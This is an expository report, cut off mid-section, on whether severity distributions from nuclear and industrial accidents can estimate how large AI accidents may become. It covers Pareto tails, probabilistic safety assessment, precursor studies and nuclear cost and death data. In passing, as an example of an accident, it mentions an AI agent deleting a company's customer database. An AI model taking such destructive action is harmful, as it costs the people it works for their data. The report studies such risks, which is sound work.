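# Industrial and nuclear accident severity as a guide to the size of AI accidents

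## What is a severity distribution, and why compare AI accidents with industrial ones?

Nuclear plants, chemical works, dams, ships and aircraft have caused serious accidents for decades, and insurers, regulators and academics have kept lists of them, with dates, deaths and costs. The accident record of AI systems is only a few years long, so there is little data for estimating how large an AI accident might become. Some forecasters and safety researchers therefore borrow the industrial data, along with a statistical tool called the severity distribution, which gives the probability that an accident, once it happens, reaches a given size in deaths, cost or another measure.

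*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) names the shortage of data on AI accidents, a common complaint in the field, as one of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. Insurers face the same shortage when they set prices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), starts from the fact that no systematic claims history exists. It therefore borrows cautiously from outside loss records, such as cyber insurance claims, using them as reference points for how large a loss might be but not for how often losses will occur. This distinction between the size and frequency of losses matters for all of what follows.

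### Reference classes, accidents and exposure

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how often something will happen, or how bad it will be, in a new case. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses car insurance as an example. An insurer might set a driver's premium using the accident records of other drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by age or type of car. There is no rule for choosing the correct set. The choice might change an estimate for car accidents by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate, but it can change an estimate for an event with no close precedent by orders of magnitude.

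In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, including the arrival of newly intelligent species, earlier inventions and product recalls. They gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also extrapolated from recorded AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people, though he called that step tenuous and a poor fit. He defends the exercise on the grounds that good forecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust, and that comparing several classes at least shows which assumptions produce high or low numbers. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. The essay on existential risk probabilities rejects deadly accidents as a reference class for AI catastrophe because they provide no information about whether anyone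 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That objection seems right for extinction, but it is weaker when the question is only how the sizes of ordinary and extraordinary accidents relate to one another.

In this report, an accident is unintended harm. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, counts any unintentional event at a nuclear energy facility that caused at least one death or $50,000 of property damage. This report excludes attacks and acts of war because attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences, so the past frequency of attacks depends on what people wanted to do. A company whose AI agent deletes its customer database has had an accident, but a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning has not. Harm that an AI system causes against its developers' wishes also counts as an accident,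 since no person intended it.

Engineers and insurers split the risk of accidents into two parts. Frequency is how often accidents happen, and severity is how bad each one is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write the split out for AI losses with a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of accidents up to time t, and X(t) is the total loss. Each Z is the size of one accident, drawn from the severity distribution. In the simplest version, the sizes do not depend on the number of accidents.

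Accident frequency only makes sense per unit of exposure, meaning the amount of the activity that can go wrong. For nuclear power the usual unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year; for aviation it may be the flight. If 400 reactors each have a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident in a year, we should expect about one such accident a year. Exposure is harder to measure for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that between 2023 and 2025 an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80 percent over the period. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions, and they think the largest losses from single incidents are rising. Both trends can hold at once, so a falling accident rate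 is not by itself evidence that the severity distribution has a thinner tail.

### The shape of the tail

A severity distribution is usually drawn as an exceedance curve, which plots the probability or frequency of accidents at or above each size. Engineers call it an F-N curve when it plots accidents per year against deaths. The curve always slopes down, and the rate at which it falls is the important feature.

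For many everyday quantities, such as human height, the curve drops so steeply that extreme values hardly exist. Accident sizes tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large events falls more slowly than exponentially with size. The standard model is the Pareto distribution. Above a threshold u, the probability that an accident is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α), for x ≥ u

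The number alpha (α) is the tail exponent, and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. At alpha 1, an accident ten times larger is ten times rarer. At 0.55, roughly the value that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the cost of nuclear accidents, it is only about 3.5 times rarer, because 10 to the power 0.55 is 3.5. The differences compound with each further step up in size:

| Tail exponent (alpha) | An accident 10 times larger is rarer by a factor of | An accident 100 times larger is rarer by a factor of | Mean size |
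|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 13 | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 3u |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 2u |

Historical catastrophes of all kinds are a simple example of alpha near 1. The LessWrong post *analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* puts the rate of events that killed at least 1 percent of a population at about 0.02 a year, and the rate of those that killed at least 10 percent at about 0.002 a year, so raising the threshold tenfold cuts the frequency to about a tenth. Similar exponents are common elsewhere. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gathers published estimates of around 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks, and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses.

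The main alternative to the Pareto is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of accident size follows a bell curve. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line, while a lognormal tail bends gradually downwards. For a lognormal with a median of 1 unit and a spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm) of 2, accidents above 10 units are 4 times rarer than accidents above 1 unit. Those above 100 units are another 12 times rarer, those above 1,000 another 39 times, and those above 10,000 another 134 times. Between 1 and 10 units, this lognormal falls about as fast as a Pareto with an exponent of 0.6, but it makes very large accidents much rarer. The mean of a lognormal is always finite.

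Why have a threshold at all? One reason is practical. Small accidents often go unreported, or nobody notices them, so the lower end of any catalogue is full of holes, and analysts set a reporting threshold and fit only what lies above it. Wheatley and colleagues use $20 million. The other reason is a theorem. Chen and Wang cite the result of Balkema, de Haan and Pickands that, for a very broad range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approach a single family, the generalized Pareto distribution:

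P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β stretches the curve, and the shape ξ (xi) determines the form of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with alpha equal to 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible size. An analyst can therefore study the large accidents without modelling the small ones, provided the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be.

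### When the average does not exist

The table gives an infinite mean when alpha is 1 or less. We can see why by dividing the possible accident sizes into bands, from u to 10u, from 10u to 100u and so on. Each band adds to the mean roughly the size of its accidents times their probability. When alpha is 1, accidents in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below and a tenth as likely, so every band adds the same amount, about 2.3u, and the sum keeps growing as bands are added. When alpha is 0.55, each band adds 2.8 times as much as the one below it. The contributions shrink quickly enough to give a finite mean only when alpha exceeds 1.

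Chen and Wang grant that no real accident can cost an infinite amount, because the money in the world is finite, and that every average of past losses is finite too. But an average is useful as an estimate only if it settles down as the data grow, and with an exponent this low it does not. At 0.55, a record with ten times as many accidents will typically have an average 6 or 7 times as high. An average computed in a quiet period will nearly always be too low, and then one accident multiplies it. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranks, such as medians and other quantiles, over methods based on averages.

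One can also impose a ceiling, since some largest possible accident must exist, though its size is a separate question. The mean is then finite but depends heavily on the ceiling. With alpha at 0.55, the formula in Wheatley and colleagues gives a mean of about 27 times the threshold if the ceiling is 1,000 times the threshold. With the same data, raising the ceiling to 10,000 times the threshold raises the mean to about 76 times the threshold.

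The same arithmetic means that the largest accident accounts for much of the total damage. Wheatley and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the largest event in a catalogue accounts for about 1 − alpha of all the damage, or 45 percent at alpha 0.55. The rule is based on an exact result about the inverse ratio, which Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits to Bingham and Teugels. For alpha between 0 and 1, the total divided by the largest event averages 1/(1 − alpha) in a long record. The largest event's average share of the total is somewhat higher than the rule of thumb gives, a little under 60 percent at alpha 0.55 when calculated from Nguyen's formula, and the share varies widely between records, however long they are. When the mean is finite, the share of the largest event shrinks towards zero as accidents accumulate. A safety regulator can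 then prevent most of the harm by cutting the number of ordinary accidents, whereas for alpha between 0 and 1 doing so may barely reduce it.

### Estimating risk without a record of accidents

Engineers who had to judge the safety of nuclear power plants in the 1970s had too few serious accidents to fit a curve to, so they used probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which American writers usually call probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees together. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a burst coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from one failure to the combinations of broken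 parts and human errors that could produce it. The analyst puts a probability on every branch, using test records where they exist and expert judgement otherwise, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10, that path leads to a release of radiation once in a million reactor-years. Adding up the paths, each with its estimated consequences, gives an exceedance curve even when the data contain no large accidents.

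The multiplication is reliable only if the analyst understands how the failures are related. If one flood can disable both the main pumps and their back-ups, treating the two failures as independent will make the answer far too small. Wheatley and colleagues also point to scenarios that nobody thought to include, and say that statistical studies of actual accidents have almost universally found that PSA underestimates the risk. They report that PSA specialists consider the comparison unfair, because most assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, while the studies count all accidents from all causes. That reply is reasonable, but it also means that most assessments don't estimate the total risk.

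The choice between the two approaches is difficult for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues for PSA because it copes well with scarce data and because past failures may be a poor guide to systems whose abilities are growing fast. Jackson and colleagues argue, however, that classical PSA requires analysts to specify failure modes in advance, which they cannot do for large language models in open-ended settings. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An accident record covers the first kind, and PSA can also address the second. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and any use of industrial accident data for AI is exposed to it.

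### How far to trust a fitted tail

Judging the reliability of a tail fitted to accident data is harder than fitting it, mainly because the accidents that matter most are the rarest. A common way to estimate alpha, the Hill estimator, takes the largest accidents in the catalogue, averages the logarithms of their sizes relative to the smallest of them, and inverts the result. Chen and Wang mention a rough practice of using the top 1 to 5 percent of the data, which is 5 to 25 accidents in a catalogue of 500. The standard error is roughly alpha divided by the square root of the number used, so 25 accidents and an estimate of 1 give a 95 percent range of about 0.6 to 1.4. The mean is infinite if alpha is 0.6 and finite if it is 1.4, and the probability that an accident exceeds 1,000 times the threshold is about 250 times higher at 0.6 than at 1.4.

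The answer also depends on which losses are used to fit the curve. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, fitted a power law to insured losses from US catastrophes between 1990 and 2004, nearly all of them natural disasters. They used the largest tenth of the losses, leaving out the top 1 percent, and got an exponent of 0.97. An earlier study had fitted a Pareto to the whole of a slightly shorter dataset and got about twice that. Under the earlier study's steeper curve, Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake looked like "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones, but they fell within the expected range under the shallower curve. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a particular disaster was an outlier.

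If the threshold is set too low, missing small accidents leave the large ones over-represented and make the tail look heavier than it is. Wheatley and colleagues found that their estimate of alpha fell when they included losses below $20 million, and took this as the usual sign of under-reporting. The historical catastrophes show a similar bend. The 1/size rule predicts about 0.2 events a year with a death rate of 0.1 percent, but the recorded figure is 0.08. The chronicles may be missing events, or the rule may stop working at that size, and we cannot tell which from the curve alone.

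A Pareto distribution, or power law, and a lognormal look similar over the range where most of the data lie but diverge beyond it. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), from a field close to AI, fits power laws to cyber losses from 2020 to 2024 and extends them to losses 100, 250 and 1,000 times larger than the largest in the data, the breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software. A statistical comparison did not clearly favor either the power law or the lognormal. The data are therefore consistent with the extrapolation but don't really support it, and a lognormal that fits them about as well could make a loss 1,000 times larger than the MOVEit breach far less likely.

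The last difficulty is that the risk changes while the accidents accumulate. After each major nuclear accident the industry changed its designs, training or procedures, and some nuclear experts conclude that there is no stable basis for statistics. Wheatley and colleagues reply that drivers and firms also learn from accidents, yet actuaries still find usable regularities in their losses, provided they test for change over time. That answer is fair for reactors, which last for decades, but weaker for AI agents, because the length of task they can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, by the figure Trout and colleagues use. However, Trout and colleagues also point out that insurers priced nuclear risk remarkably well in the 1970s with very little data, so a short accident record doesn't necessarily rule out useful estimates.

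It is still unclear whether the industrial record, with all these weaknesses, can be used to estimate the tail well enough to say how often very large accidents happen relative to small ones. If it can, the next question is whether AI accidents arise in a similar enough way for that tail to apply to them.

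## How costly do nuclear accidents get?

By most recent estimates, the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each cost more than $150 billion. Most of the accidents on researchers' lists cost less than a thousandth of that. Statisticians have fitted severity distributions to these losses several times, and engineers have estimated the risk of such losses from failure scenarios. Nuclear power is therefore a good test of how well anyone can estimate the risk of the largest industrial accidents.

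### The first fitted distributions

Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, started with a list of 102 accidents between 1957 and 2011 that the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool had compiled. They kept the 61 that cost more than $20 million, because smaller ones seemed to be reported arbitrarily. More than half of the small losses came from the United States, and a typical one was a maintenance worker's fall through an unmarked manhole. They estimated a rate of 0.0029 accidents per reactor-year.

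They then fitted a Pareto distribution to the losses in several ways. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent alpha that makes the observed losses most probable, gave 0.56 for all 61 accidents, with a standard error of 0.07. The 19 largest losses alone gave 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. All their estimates of alpha were below 1, which implies an infinite mean loss, so they concluded that no finite premium could pay for unlimited insurance against nuclear accidents.

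Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used a version of the same list with 99 events and found an exponent of about 0.7 (± 0.1). The list has 0.55 events a year before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. The distribution of severity showed no statistically significant difference between the three periods. Sornette and his co-authors inferred that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but no better at stopping them from growing.

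They also proposed a mechanism for the heavy tail. Suppose that an accident moves through stages, that each stage leads to another with probability β, and that each new stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. The chance of reaching stage n is β^n, while the damage by then is roughly proportional to Λ^n. If Λ is greater than 1, large losses follow a power law with the exponent

α = |ln β| / ln Λ

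Fitting this model to the accident record gave a β of 0.95 and a Λ of 1.10, which imply an alpha of 0.54. Fitting it to the loss curve from a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) gave 0.90 and 1.05, which imply an alpha of about 2.2. Only the second fit has a tail with a finite mean, although each parameter differs by just 0.05. The model is very crude, since real safety barriers differ from one another and both parameters come from the curves that the model is supposed to explain. But it makes it plausible that small errors in engineers' estimates for each step could lead them to badly misjudge the largest accidents.

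### A larger list and a possible change in 1979

Wheatley and colleagues extended the list to 174 accidents in a 2015 preprint. They searched English-language newspapers, company press releases, regulatory filings and academic papers for nuclear terms alongside words such as "meltdown" and "leak". The list covers accidents at uranium mines and fuel factories as well as reactors. The cost of each accident, in 2013 dollars, includes destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims. They added $6 million for each death, the low end of the values US government agencies place on a life. A thousand deaths would add $6 billion, so the choice of death toll for Fukushima makes little difference to its total of $166 billion.

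The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards, with a marked drop around the time of Chernobyl but no statistically significant decline after 1986. The recommended estimate for 2014 was 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one accident a year among the 388 reactors then operating. The rate varied widely by region. From 1980 to 2014 it was 0.0074 in North America and 0.0025 in Western Europe. North American plants may have had accidents at three times the rate, but a search of English-language sources would also find more of the accidents that happened there. Hofert and Wüthrich had noticed a similar problem in their data for Asia, where every accident on their list came from India or Japan.

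In the preprint's data, the median loss among accidents above the $20 million threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became heavier. The tail fell off exponentially before 1980, while later losses fitted a Pareto distribution with an alpha of about 0.55. That estimate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for thresholds from $20 million to $1 billion. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all 174 accidents. The researchers suggested that the industry's reforms after Three Mile Island had suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones.

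A test of whether the two periods share one distribution gave a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers chose 1980 as the dividing line after seeing a shift in the plotted data, so the evidence for a change is weaker than the p-value suggests. They also thought it plausible that the industry reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if plants were no safer. Hofert and Wüthrich suspected the same bias in American reports after 1979. Sornette and colleagues had earlier found no change, using data on fewer accidents.

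The exponent of 0.55 depends on this choice. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted the whole period as one in an appendix, a single Pareto distribution fitted badly. A lognormal did about as well as a pair of Pareto distributions joined at $800 million, with an exponent of 0.27 below that point and 0.87 above it. A lognormal has a finite mean, and the joined distributions would too if the upper exponent were above 1, which is possible given its standard error of 0.16. Losses since 1980 do look extremely heavy-tailed, but the claim that their mean is infinite is less certain than the 0.55 estimate alone suggests.

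### What counts as the cost of an accident?

The peer-reviewed version of the study differs from the preprint in data and method, though people often cite the two as if they were the same. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) summarises the later dataset, which has 216 events, 104 of them above $20 million. The journal article by Wheatley and colleagues puts the accident rate at about 0.003 per reactor-year and alpha at 0.5 to 0.6, close to the earlier figures. The costs of individual accidents changed much more. The list in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), published for the University of Sussex, puts the cost of Chernobyl at $259 billion, eight times the preprint's figure. Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons plant that ranked fourth in the preprint, is no longer among the 15 costliest.

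Two years later Wheatley and Sornette, joined by the nuclear engineer Wolfgang Kröger, estimated the costs again. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe about 900 events in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, more than 90 percent of them with official sources, and call the database "of much higher quality" than Sovacool's. They included the cost of replacement electricity and of the safety upgrades that an accident forced on other plants, which greatly increased the estimated cost of Three Mile Island.

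| Accident | 2015 preprint ($ billion) | Published dataset ($ billion) | 2018 database ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |

The 2018 figure for Three Mile Island includes $100 billion to $200 billion for upgrades at other plants. The researchers concede that one could leave this out, since the upgrades also brought benefits. By the same accounting, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama cost $32 billion to $54 billion. A worker started the fire while looking for air leaks with a candle. It caused no meltdown, and most of the cost came from changes that other American plants had to make.

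A fitted exponent depends on the ratios between losses, and these ratios differ widely between sources. Fukushima cost 60 times as much as Three Mile Island in the preprint, 15 times as much in the published dataset and about twice as much in the 2018 database. The finding that a few accidents account for most of the total cost is more robust. Chernobyl and Fukushima make up 84 percent of the total in the published dataset. The three accidents in the table make up about 80 percent in the 2018 database, although that total leaves out the clean-up of Sellafield, a British site with a long history of military and civilian nuclear work.

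### How often should we expect another Fukushima?

The preprint estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The published version changed that period to 60 to 150 years, and changed the period for an accident like Three Mile Island from 10 years to between 10 and 20. These are median waiting times. The return period, or average interval between such accidents, is about 1.4 times as long, so the preprint's 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 75 years. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), an article about an intermediate version with 184 events, puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50 percent.

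A simple calculation shows how sensitive these figures are. A rate of 0.0025 accidents per reactor-year and 388 reactors give 0.97 accidents a year above $20 million. Fukushima cost $166,089 million, or about 8,300 times the threshold. The return period is then

T = 1 / (0.97 × 8,300^(−α))

| Tail exponent (alpha) | Share of accidents at least as costly as Fukushima | Return period |
|---|---|---|
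| 0.4 | 1 in 37 | 38 years |
| 0.55 | 1 in 143 | 147 years |
| 0.7 | 1 in 554 | about 570 years |

The outer rows lie one standard error (0.15) either side of the central estimate, using the standard error that Wheatley and colleagues report for the exponent of losses between $20 million and $1.1 billion. If a single Pareto distribution holds for all 59 losses after 1980, the standard error is only about 0.07, and the range of return periods narrows to 80 to 280 years. But this assumes that the curve has the same shape even for the largest losses, which 59 losses cannot establish. Hofert and Wüthrich's final model has a kink at $150 million, with an alpha of 0.78 above it, and gives a return period of about 540 years for the same loss. The uncertainty in the accident rate matters much less. With alpha fixed at 0.55, raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 only shortens the return period from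 184 years to 123.

This spread carries over to any estimate of the size of AI accidents that uses the nuclear exponent, even if AI accidents turn out to closely resemble nuclear ones.

### The official scale and its critics

Nuclear accidents are usually ranked by the International Atomic Energy Agency's International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) rather than by cost. The scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. INES scores could be found for only 72 of the preprint's 174 accidents. The preprint criticises the scores as crude and inconsistent, and points out that the agency has a duty to promote nuclear energy as well as to regulate it. In its data, cost rose about 2.7 times per INES level, and Fukushima would have needed a score of 10.6 to fit that trend.

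That last criticism is a little unfair, since INES is not meant to measure money. A better objection is that INES underrates near misses. Wheatley and colleagues explain in their 2018 database paper that an event that stops short of an accident can score at most 3, even if it came very close to a catastrophe. By their reckoning, an event with a 10 percent chance of becoming a level 7 accident should score 6. Cost, by contrast, can overstate danger, because an expensive event need not be a dangerous one. In 2007 an earthquake shut down all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, and the lost output and repairs cost at least $12.6 billion. The event scored 0 on INES, and Wheatley and colleagues credit the plant's generous safety margins for how well it withstood the earthquake.

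### Are the largest releases dragon kings?

The preprint also contains a test for dragon kings. It uses the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which is based on the amount of radioactivity that escapes:

M = log₁₀(20R)

R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. M is logarithmic, so each extra point means a release ten times larger, and an exponential distribution of M corresponds to a Pareto distribution of the release.

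Wheatley and colleagues had 15 events with magnitudes above 3.5. Eleven of them follow an exponential curve that ends a little above 5. The other four all lie between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. To test whether this upper cluster could be chance, they compared a plain exponential distribution with a mixture of an exponential and a bell curve:

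f(M) = π·a·e^(−a(M − 3.5)) + (1 − π)·φ(M; μ, σ)

Here *a* sets how fast the exponential falls, φ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π is the share of events in the exponential part. The best fit put 74 percent of events in the exponential part and the rest in a narrow bell curve centred on 7.68. Each of the four large releases had a probability of at least 94 percent of belonging to the bell curve, while the fifth largest had a probability of almost zero. The mixture fitted better than the plain exponential (p = 0.04). The paper suggests that above a magnitude of about 5, a cascade of failures makes an accident uncontrollable.

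Fifteen data points are too few to support much of this. With the four large events kept from influencing the slope, the estimate of a is 0.72, and we would expect about one of the 15 events to exceed a magnitude of 7.3. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If a were one standard error lower, we would expect three, close to the four observed. The p-value is also doubtful. The preprint cites a standard large-sample formula for it, which fails when the simpler model has no bell curve, because the curve's centre and width then have no meaning. It is also unclear which events belong in the cluster. Sornette and colleagues had left Three Mile Island out of their own count of large releases, on the grounds that little radioactive gas and iodine escaped.

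A separate methods paper, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015), compared several tests on simulated data, and the mixture model was the best at finding clusters of outliers. However, all the tests were highly sensitive to the assumed distribution of ordinary events, so an analyst who assumes the wrong distribution can easily find dragon kings that do not exist. The evidence from costs in the preprint was weaker, with p-values of around 0.1 for the three largest losses, but the published article reports a significant dragon-king regime in both radiation and cost. A separate mechanism for the worst nuclear accidents is a reasonable hypothesis, but four events are too few to justify relying on it.

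### Why safety assessments give lower figures

PSA has three levels. Level 1 estimates how often a reactor's core will be damaged, and level 2 estimates how often a large amount of radioactive material will escape early in an accident. Level 3 estimates the release's effects on people and the environment. For the common light-water reactors, Sornette and colleagues give typical estimates for core damage of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with large early releases about ten times rarer.

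Nuclear accidents have been more frequent than probabilistic safety assessments (PSAs) predict. In its first 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, the industry had three to five cases of core damage, depending on whether the three melted reactors at Fukushima are counted separately. The most pessimistic typical PSA figure predicts about one. It also predicts 0.1 large releases, but there were two to four. Sornette and colleagues say these numbers are too small for broad conclusions, so they examined the full range of losses. They found that accidents costing more than $1 billion occurred about 100 times as often as the PSA curve implied. Hofert and Wüthrich found a similar gap. They estimated the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion at 3 in 100,000 for an average plant, whereas a 1998 assessment of the Swiss plant at Mühleberg gave 1 in 10 million.

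The comparison of costs is weaker than it looks because a level 3 assessment mainly covers the harm from escaping radiation, while a list of costly events also includes long shutdowns in which no radiation escaped. At the Cook plant in Michigan, concerns about the design of the containment system closed both reactors for three years from 1997, at a cost of at least $3.6 billion. Core damage is a fairer test because assessments and accident records count the same event, and the gap between them is smaller. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) divides five damaged cores by 15,000 reactor-years and gets about 3 in 10,000, with a 95 percent range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The pessimistic end of the PSA range just reaches the bottom of that interval, and the optimistic end is well below it.

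Defenders of PSA can point to limits of the historical method. The record pools reactors of different designs, including the Chernobyl type, whose weaknesses modern reactors do not share. Hofert and Wüthrich accept that their results apply only to an average plant. Accidents have also changed how reactors are built and run. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants and new emergency procedures, and Fukushima led designers towards cooling systems that work for long periods without mains power. The quality of the cost data is also a problem. Sornette and colleagues themselves warned that Sovacool's list was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

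Many PSAs cover one reactor at a time and rely on its surroundings staying intact and its staff maintaining a good safety culture. Those assumptions fail when a tsunami floods several reactors at once. Nobody can prove that a PSA includes every route to an accident, even one as detailed as that for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation and covers hazards as unlikely as solar storms. Between 2000 and 2010, 30 percent of the significant near misses at American plants followed sequences that were missing from the regulator's PSA models. Kröger, Wheatley and their co-authors conclude that PSA is most useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, and much less reliable as a measure of total risk.

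### Learning from near misses

Precursor studies combine the two methods. A precursor is an event that would have damaged a reactor core if something else had also gone wrong. For example, the 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 kilometres south of the one that melted down. One of its external power lines survived, the operators kept control, and no core melted. Serious accidents often follow similar, milder events. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, two years before the same kind of failure at Three Mile Island.

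For each precursor, an analyst uses a PSA model to estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage. The sum of these probabilities, divided by the reactor-years of operation, gives an estimated rate of core damage. For instance, 100 precursors that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core count as 0.1 core-damage accidents. Over 1,000 reactor-years, that is a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This method provides a far larger sample, with hundreds of precursors instead of five damaged cores.

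The results are more favourable to the industry than those of the cost studies. Wheatley and colleagues found that the core-damage rate at American reactors fell by two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island. It has averaged about 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years since 1980, and more recent values roughly match those from probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The rate for Northern and Western Europe and Canada is 1.1 per 10,000 reactor-years over their whole history. The estimate for Japan, South Korea and India is more than ten times that rate, almost entirely because of the 2011 tsunami.

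The probability attached to each precursor comes from a PSA model, so these figures are not an independent check on PSA. If the model omits a way for a disaster to happen, the precursor estimate will usually omit it too. The inputs are even rougher outside the United States, where the researchers had to convert INES scores into probabilities despite their criticisms of the scale. They acknowledge that the method may not fully capture accidents that a plant's designers didn't plan for, such as Fukushima.

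The same paper combines a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year with an average cost of $100 billion per accident. This gives an expected loss of $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is similar to the figure for renewable energy and several times lower than the figure for fossil fuels. The preprint sounded much more alarming when it compared the yearly loss to the price of a new nuclear plant. But its central figure, $1.5 billion a year if no accident can exceed Fukushima, is only about $4 million per reactor-year, less than half the other paper's estimate.

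The database has since grown to 1,250 events (Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues, 2021, *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*). In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) used precursor data to study the risk from the world's reactors. Precursor severities followed a Pareto distribution, again with a separate dragon-king regime at the top. They attribute 95 percent of the risk to external factors, which many PSAs leave out, and this may explain much of the gap between those assessments and the historical record. They calculate that accidents on the scale of Fukushima would happen about once in 300 years if new designs dealt with these factors. That interval is roughly twice the 147 years that an alpha of 0.55 gives for existing reactors, and well within the 38 to 570 years found by varying the exponent.

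## How many people did Chernobyl and Fukushima kill?

Published estimates of the death toll from Chernobyl run from about 30 to almost a million, so anyone compiling a list of accidents has to choose between them. *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector* (Hirschberg, 2016) lists 31 immediate deaths from severe nuclear accidents between 1970 and 2008, all of them from Chernobyl. It treats latent deaths separately, meaning those that occur years after an accident and that researchers can only estimate statistically, such as most cancers from radiation. Using 4,000 deaths instead, the figure journalists report most often, would make the recorded death toll about 130 times as large.

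### Deaths that doctors can identify

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 killed two workers. Another 134 plant operators, firefighters and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness caused by a very large dose of radiation, and 28 of them died in the following weeks. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, 19 of the survivors had died by 2006. Most died of causes such as heart attacks, tuberculosis and liver disease, but five died of cancer. Radiation may have caused some of those cancers, but tumours caused by radiation usually can't be distinguished from others.

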